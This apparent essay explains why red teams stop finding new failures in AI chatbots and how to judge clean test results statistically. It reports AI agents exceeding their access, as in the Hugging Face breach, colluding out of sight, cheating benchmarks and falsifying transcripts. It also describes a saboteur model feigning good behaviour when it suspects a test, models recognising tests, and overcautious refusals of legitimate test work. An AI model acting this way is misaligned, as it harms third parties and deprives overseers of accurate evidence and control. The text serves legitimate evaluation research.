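The model that runs the tool can also leave gaps. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the tool's developers, told Help Net Security that models with strong safeguards sometimes refused to prepare legitimate tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, because they took the operator's goal to be harmful. An operator who didn't check the refusals could mistake an untested category for a safe one. Dheekonda also thinks that skilled people still do better than the agent on new kinds of system, where there are few past attacks to draw on, though the developers had not formally compared the agent with experts.

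A tester can trigger a failure and still miss it because of how answers are scored. Feffer and colleagues point out that automated red teams often rely on judges trained on existing collections of offensive text, which contain only certain types of offence. If the model being tested produces another type, the judge may mark the answer as harmless.

A list can also make unequal categories look equal. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. For each category, they multiplied the share of benchmark prompts the model did not refuse by how often the category came up in a large collection of real conversations.

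| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 queries |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 queries |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 queries |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 queries |

The last column is recalculated from the first two because the paper's own results for violence and sexual content don't match its inputs. The refusal rates are fairly similar, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 800. The exposure estimates are rough because real users rarely phrase requests as a benchmark does. They also ignore severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' survey distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason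 for their levels.

Prizes have a similar effect. In the 2025 contest for attacking AI agents, someone who noticed a failure outside the organisers' scenarios had no financial reason to pursue it.

### Would testers spread out without a list?

All this suggests that lists narrow the search, but testers without lists may not search more widely. Feffer and colleagues found that developers often gave red teams a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, hoping for more varied results, which they didn't always get. STAR's assignments didn't broaden coverage either, but they did direct testers to the areas its designers wanted tested.

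A list therefore has an advantage over telling people to be creative. It gets testers to look at the dull or difficult classes they would otherwise skip. It also helps beginners, who may not know that a chatbot can reveal its hidden instructions until they read it on a list. And a bank that hires a new red team every year can compare the results only if the teams cover some of the same classes.

The main danger is that testers may treat the list as the whole job and stop once they have covered every item. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from Wood and Duggan that red-teaming is not an audit, and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

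A calculation can help testers divide their time between the list and open-ended testing. Suppose a chatbot has 20 failures in the listed classes and 40 outside them. A day of testing from the list finds each listed failure with probability 0.3, and a day of open-ended testing finds each unlisted one with probability 0.03.

| How the bank spends ten days | Listed failures found | Unlisted failures found | Total |
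|---|---|---|---|
| All on the list | 19.4 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Five days on each | 16.6 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| All on open-ended testing | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Testers would find six failures on the first day with the list and 1.2 on the first day of open-ended testing, so the bank should start with the list. By the sixth day on the list, the expected number of new failures has dropped to about one, and open-ended testing has become the better choice. On the tenth day, testers would find only 0.2. If the bank spent all ten days on the list, the log would look almost complete, but 40 failures would still be missing from it.

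Nobody knows the real probabilities in advance, so the even split is only an illustration. To measure the effect, researchers could give a list to only half of a group of red teams and have every team test the same model for the same number of hours. They would then count the distinct failures that each half found inside the listed classes and outside them. They would need both counts because the teams with a list might find more failures overall while missing every one outside the listed classes.

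An open-ended search is also of little use if the reporting form has no place for what testers find. Yu and colleagues recommend permanent channels for outsiders to submit red-teaming findings, with credit for contributors and regular updates to the benchmark. The bank could start by adding the missing "other" box to its form and having someone read the entries.

### New abilities bring new kinds of failure

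A list of failures that was complete last year can become incomplete when the system changes. If the bank's chatbot can only talk, the worst it can do is say something wrong or reveal something private. Once the bank lets it move money, it can also pay the wrong person or pay the right one twice, and testing the old chatbot could not have found those failures.

OWASP's list shows the same development. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third as companies gave models more tools and permissions. In December 2025, OWASP also published a separate Top 10 for agents, which covers models that take actions, remember information between sessions and trigger events in other systems. The list for applications now deals mainly with models built into larger programs.

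Some failures appear only when several models interact. Yu and colleagues' survey includes two benchmarks that looked for unforeseen risks. One of them, LLMArena, has models interact and revealed herding, in which models follow what the others do. A red team that tests one copy of a model at a time can't find this, however many prompts it tries.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents used the internet and contacted one another without permission, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

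Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them so that they could cheat. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days there in total, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

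OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Tasks that every model fails can't be used to rank the models, but these led to the evaluation's most important finding because they showed what agents do when they can't succeed honestly.

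The benchmark score would not have revealed any of this. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked an agent's answer but not how the agent got it, so an agent that cheated could pass.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet. On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down an internal server. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

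OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the board or understand its significance. It blames the way warnings travelled through the company, not a list of failures. Still, the response shows how people can treat an unfamiliar failure as a familiar one. The team fixed the server's security holes, but separate agents kept working together, which was the stranger part of the problem.

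### Did the existing lists cover this?

Whether the attack was a new kind of failure depends on how finely we group failures. If we group them broadly, it was another example of a known one. OpenAI says that a main cause was agents trying to cheat on their tasks, and researchers have known about this class of failure, "reward hacking", for at least a decade. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had also warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

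OWASP's "excessive agency" fits less well. It mostly concerns tools and permissions that a developer has given a model unnecessarily, whereas OpenAI's agents obtained access that the company had tried to withhold. OWASP's list for agents is a closer match because it deals with models as actors. But a tester who read "excessive agency" and checked the chatbot's permissions would not have been looking for hundreds of agents secretly pooling their work. If we group failures by behaviour, this secret pooling was new to the people running the tests.

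Anthropic soon reported cases with a different cause. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment had left the connection open. These cases are much closer to excessive agency in OWASP's sense, since the models had access that nobody meant to give them.

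The same open connection would have mattered less if the model had been too weak to use it. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 exercises, and the earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026. We don't know how long the connection had been open, so we can't say that better models alone made a harmless mistake serious, but they must have contributed.

Claude, by contrast, used old methods. Anthropic mentions weak passwords and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the late 1990s, and it still appears near the top of MITRE's yearly ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses in CWE. New cases keep appearing because people make the same mistake in new software. So a class of weakness can be well known for decades and still be a good place to search.

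### What people found once they knew what to look for

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search the records of its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It began on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six were involved in the incidents. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance. Anthropic found the six quickly because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

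This is the best evidence that publicity about one failure can help others find more. Anthropic found the incidents in its existing records, without running any new tests. Its agents had behaved similarly to OpenAI's, but the problem needed a different fix, because OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier while nothing had blocked Anthropic's.

It is less clear that a list would have had the same effect. Bengio and colleagues' warning about loopholes was five months old by then, and excessive agency had been on OWASP's list since at least the previous year. A specific case at a competitor prompted Anthropic to search, and it included a sign Anthropic could check for in its own files. A list entry with a few such cases attached would probably help testers more than one with only a heading and a definition. The embarrassment of a public incident may have mattered as much as the information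 in it.

As OpenAI continued its review, it also found a breach of an Australian government health website and at least six other attempted breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, an AI security firm, independently found signs of further attempts.

| What the agents reached or tried to reach | How people found out |
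|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own staff detected the attack, and OpenAI connected it to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Three organisations, by Claude models | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An Australian government health website | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau | OpenAI's continuing review |
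| A US Department of Education website, without success | Transluce's separate investigation |

In every row except the first, people already had an example of this kind of behaviour and found the case by looking for more. Hindustan Times also reports that Meta's and Google's agents have been involved in such incidents, but that alone doesn't show whether either company searched because of OpenAI's disclosure. The main evidence therefore comes from Anthropic and from OpenAI's own review.

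The growing number of cases partly reflects a wider definition. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, OpenAI now places such behaviour in a broad category of "model misalignment". The category includes agents that retrieved public information in ways their developers had not intended, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents, but these too range from agents that escaped a test environment to agents that faked results. Such totals can rise because of better searching, looser grouping or more frequent misbehaviour by agents.

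OpenAI has since built an evaluation of this behaviour, which measures how readily a model compromises the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also used what it learned from the attack to improve the automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI knew what the monitors had to catch when it improved them.

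Other developers will probably copy such tests, and they should. But a developer that searches its records only for internet access could again miss failures that aren't on its list. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A search for internet access would not flag the falsification, and it could also miss internet access if an agent had altered that part of the record.

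## What can be concluded when another round of testing finds nothing new?

Suppose the bank hires one more team, which sends the chatbot 520 different requests for other customers' data, and the chatbot refuses every one. It could still have a failure that those requests missed. If it fails on a share p of such requests, and the requests are independent, it passes all 520 with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is 0.57%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same upper limit.

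If customers make 10,000 such requests a day, a rate of 0.57% means 57 failures a day. The table, which uses figures from Kaur, shows how easily testing can miss a rare failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests. Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group, but anyone can check these figures with a calculator.

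Clean results are still useful when failures would be fairly common. A clean result on 520 requests is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it would help the bank tell which rate is right. Kaur adds that a clean result here is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure would be. This is true but a little misleading, because a single failure would also favour the lower rate. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 requests.

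The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Refusing 520 requests in English, for example, does not bound the chatbot's failure rate in Polish.

### When 520 tests are worth 274

Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

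where n is the number of tests, m is the average number in a cluster of similar tests, and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If ρ is 0, similar tests are no more likely to agree than any others. If it is 1, each cluster passes or fails as a whole. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 tests carry as much information as 520/1.9, or about 274, independent ones.

Putting 274 into the earlier formula raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between clusters. With these numbers, such a model gives a limit of about 0.8%.

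Real benchmarks can lose more than this. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of four security tests by meaning and estimated the number of separate groups. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the amount of evidence by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 520 prompts would provide as much evidence as 93 to 400 independent ones. The study used two small, old models, but its corrected estimates predicted results on unseen prompts better than the usual estimates in almost every case.

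*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, shows how much similar questions can reduce the information a test provides. Its questions come in clusters of about 45, each built from one rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 within clusters. Roughly 5,000 questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raises the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

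Adding more tests to the same clusters hardly helps. As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches a limit of 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand variants of one request give less information than ten independent requests. The same limit applies when a tester asks an AI judge to grade an answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that treating ten ratings as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small. Ten such ratings give about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more ratings would never raise that above 1.5.

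Testers also need to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which matters more to users.

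### One campaign is one test

Red teamers usually choose each message based on the chatbot's last answer, rather than working through a fixed list. If the first few of a hundred messages lead to a dead end, the rest may have had no chance of finding a failure. Kaur counts the whole sequence as a single test. A second test has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

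The upper limit on the failure rate depends on the unit counted. If each of the bank's three teams sends 100 messages and finds nothing, counting messages gives an upper limit of 1% per message. Counting campaigns is more useful because the limit then applies to the chance that another team of the same kind would find a failure.

| Independent campaigns that found nothing | Chance that the next finds a failure could still be as high as |
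|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these figures hold only if the teams are independent. Teams that plan from the same list or use the same testing tool resemble prompts from one template, so the same correction gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, ten teams provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide less than two independent teams would. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for real red teams, so the bank can't look up how much to discount their reports.

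### Would the method have found anything?

A clean result is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the method would probably have found a failure in an unsafe one. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the method reports failures in acceptably safe models, which can happen if the judge is too strict or if almost any model fails under enough pressure.

Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and reports one in 10% of safe models. It finds nothing in the other 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely if the model is safe as it is if the model is unsafe. The figures here and in the other rows of this table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

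| Method | Reports a failure in an unsafe model | Reports a failure in a safe model | How much a clean result favours "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign that discriminates well | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| Five campaigns that discriminate badly | 90% each | 85% each | 7.6 times |
| Any number of campaigns that don't discriminate | 90% each | 90% each | Not at all |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 times |

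The bank learns nothing from the failure of a method that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, even though the method's attack success rate is 90%. The fixed prompts succeed far less often, but the bank still learns a little when they find nothing. It would need about 4,400 such prompts to learn as much as it would from one campaign of the best kind.

### Attack success rates that can't be compared

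A falling attack success rate may not show that failures are running out. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often lack support. For a comparison to be supported, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

Published success rates often fail the first condition because studies define "success" differently. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 2% success rate if every attempt counts separately, but a 64% success rate if a request counts as a success when any of 50 attempts works. More data would not fix this mismatch, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

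The second condition can fail because of the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automatic judges grade the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for the newer one), and another rated it less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found little difference between them (4.2% against 5.0%).

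All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, but successes were so rare that the remaining disagreements matter. The human labels come from one person, so they aren't a perfect standard either. Still, one judge missed 21 of the 48 answers that this person counted as successes, and another missed 35. If a bank switched to either judge between two rounds of testing, its chatbot's failures could appear to run out even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

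### Planting failures to see who finds them

Testers can learn how often a method would find a failure by trying it on a model with known failures, which is called a positive control. For example, the bank could remove an access check in a test copy of the chatbot and see whether its teams notice. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch the problem.

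In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about what was wrong with it. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

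The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, depending on how the researchers had trained the target. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A report of "nothing found" from this agent would therefore have been wrong quite often, especially for the models trained best to conceal their behaviour.

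The experiment also shows when a different search method is more useful than another run of a similar one. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 using the tool that generated varied prompts. At those rates, ten more ordinary runs would have about a 48% chance of finding the behaviour, while a single run with the tool would have a 94% chance. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example because the difference was large, so it isn't typical.

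A tool can lower an agent's average success and still help it find particular behaviors. When the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success fell to 30.9%. But it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on models that deferred to users, compared with 17 without Petri. On models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. A developer who kept only the tool with the best average would be less able to detect some behaviors, such as deference to users.

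People have done well in similar tests. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. He correctly classified all five within two hours, with help from an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 transcripts. The agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them. A round of testing can therefore produce evidence of a failure that nobody notices.

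Unusually, this experiment included two harmless models, so it also tested for false alarms. Five models are too few to measure the detection rate or the false alarm rate well. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms out of two are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the success rate in another Anthropic test rose to 42% when an agent combined the findings of several investigations.

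If the bank's teams find seven of ten planted failures and 14 natural ones, the bank could estimate that the chatbot has 14/0.7, or 20, natural failures. This is capture-recapture with the bank as the first team. It works only if planted failures are as hard to find as natural ones, and they may well be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to behave in one specific way may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges by itself. Testers who know that failures have been planted may also search harder. And the bank can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of.

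### How many users would meet an undiscovered failure?

The tests so far measure what testers can find, but a bank about to release a chatbot may care more about what its customers will encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate (the number of failures seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations) to real users instead of a fuzzer's random inputs. A failure that many users would encounter then counts for more than one in a menu nobody opens.

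Suppose 10,000 customers try the bank's new chatbot and send 300 reports, and 30 of the failures appear only once. Dividing 30 by 10,000 suggests that at most about 0.3% of future customers would meet a failure that the trial missed. The bank needs to count the customers who had no trouble to make this estimate. Dividing 30 by the 300 reports instead gives 10%, the chance that the next report describes a new failure.

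The formula assumes that the trial customers are a random sample of later ones and that the bank records every encounter with a failure, including duplicates. Red-team reports don't meet the first assumption, because red teams deliberately behave unlike ordinary customers.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the formula only on invented populations. In one with 20 equally common bugs, the formula gave an average of 29.3% after 25 observations, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But its figure was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples. That share rose to 57% with 50 observations and 89% with 100. The formula is an upper bound only on average, so a bank that runs one small trial could easily get a figure that is too low.

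The paper also claims that the formula automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, since users can't reach those without getting past the first one. This seems right only for the version in the trial. If 3,000 customers get stuck at the login screen and the bank repairs it, all 3,000 could run into a second failure behind it. The formula would have given no warning, because it uses the count of failures seen once, and the login failure was seen 3,000 times. The bank needs to collect new data after a repair like that.

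### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A test of 1,000 requests can be informative even if every answer is safe, because some requests may bring the model much closer to a bad answer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict what will happen when far more people use the model.

For each request, researchers measure the probability that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour, then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

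| Number of requests | Highest probability for any one request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. The real method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. It assumes the pattern holds for rarer requests and that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones.

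Jones and colleagues mainly tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, which brought the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

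This is an improvement on reporting zero failures, and the bank could learn of a failure before any customer meets it. But most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also didn't test the method against attackers who adapt to the model. The method can show that a known kind of failure is still possible, but not whether the list of known kinds is complete, because it can't predict a failure that nobody has defined.

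### A procedure for several teams

The bank can combine these methods to investigate why its teams have stopped finding new failures.

1. Freeze one version of the chatbot and decide in advance what counts as the same failure.
2. Plant some failures in a separate test copy and record how many each team finds.
3. Have the teams work separately and log every finding, including duplicates, with the hours spent and the source of the idea.
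4. Count the failures that only one team found, and estimate how many new ones another similar team would add.
5. Hire two more teams for the same number of hours. One should resemble the earlier teams, and the other should differ in something they all have in common, such as language, tools or access.
6. Compare how many new failures the two teams add.

The bank could record the source of each test idea using labels from Zhang and colleagues. CART records whether a test replays a known case, adapts one, uses one as the starting point for something broader, or isn't based on a known case. These labels come from the program's records, not from how similar two texts look. If nearly all the bank's tests started from known cases, a lack of new findings may just mean that the teams have used up those cases.

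Suppose five teams make 90 findings covering 30 distinct failures, three of which only one team found. The chance that a similar team's next finding is new is about 3/90, or 3%. If a sixth team of the same kind makes 18 findings, the expected number of new failures is 0.6, so finding one would be unsurprising. If a seventh team works in Polish, unlike the others, and finds six new failures, the 3% estimate doesn't cover that result because it applies only to similar teams.

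Luck could explain some of the Polish team's apparent advantage. If each of the seven new failures had been equally likely to come from either team, the Polish team would have found at least six of them about 6% of the time. The evidence is also weaker if all six came from one breakthrough, because they would then count as little more than one independent success. The bank should hire a second Polish-speaking team before drawing a firm conclusion.

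| New failures from the similar team | New failures from the different team | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Several | The earlier teams shared habits that hid these failures |
| Several | Several | The search was not finished, and more of either kind of testing will help |
| Several | Almost none | The earlier approach still works, and the new team is weak or searched an area with few failures |
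| Almost none | Almost none | Failures are rare for both kinds of team, if both found most of the planted ones |

Developers hope for the result in the last row, but its value depends heavily on how many of the planted failures the different team found. If it found only two of ten, its lack of new findings means very little. Even if it found nine, the result supports exhaustion only for the two kinds of search that the bank tried, and a third kind of team could still find new failures.

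Anthropic and OpenAI did part of such a procedure when they tested each other's public models. Anthropic says OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. To find out whether OpenAI's different approach was the reason, Anthropic would have needed another team of its own to spend the same number of hours on the same models.

### When the model notices the test

The procedure can fail completely if the chatbot behaves better during tests. Both new teams would then find almost nothing, as in the last row of the table, while customers kept encountering failures. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

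Planted failures may not reveal whether the chatbot behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test. A test copy with a missing access check would still show that failure during testing, so the teams would find it and the bank would trust them too much. Kaur makes the same point about any control model that behaves more openly than the model under test. More testing wouldn't help much either, because if the chatbot becomes cautious whenever it recognises a test, a thousand tests would mostly measure the same cautious behaviour.

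The Anthropic audit did not test this case, because the company had not trained its saboteurs to recognise tests or hide. One of them still wrote in its reasoning that, if the situation was a test, refusing might win it trust and more freedom to sabotage later. It did refuse, and an auditor who saw only its answer, without the reasoning, would have recorded good behaviour.

To check whether the chatbot behaves differently in the test environment, the bank could take a few hundred real customer conversations and have the same version of the chatbot answer them again, half in the test environment and half in a copy that looks exactly like the live service. If the chatbot is clearly more cautious in the test environment, the bank should discount the clean results from every team. Even if there is no difference, the chatbot may still recognise an attack by its content, since ordinary customers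 rarely write like a red team, so the bank would also need to check its live records for failures that no team had reported.
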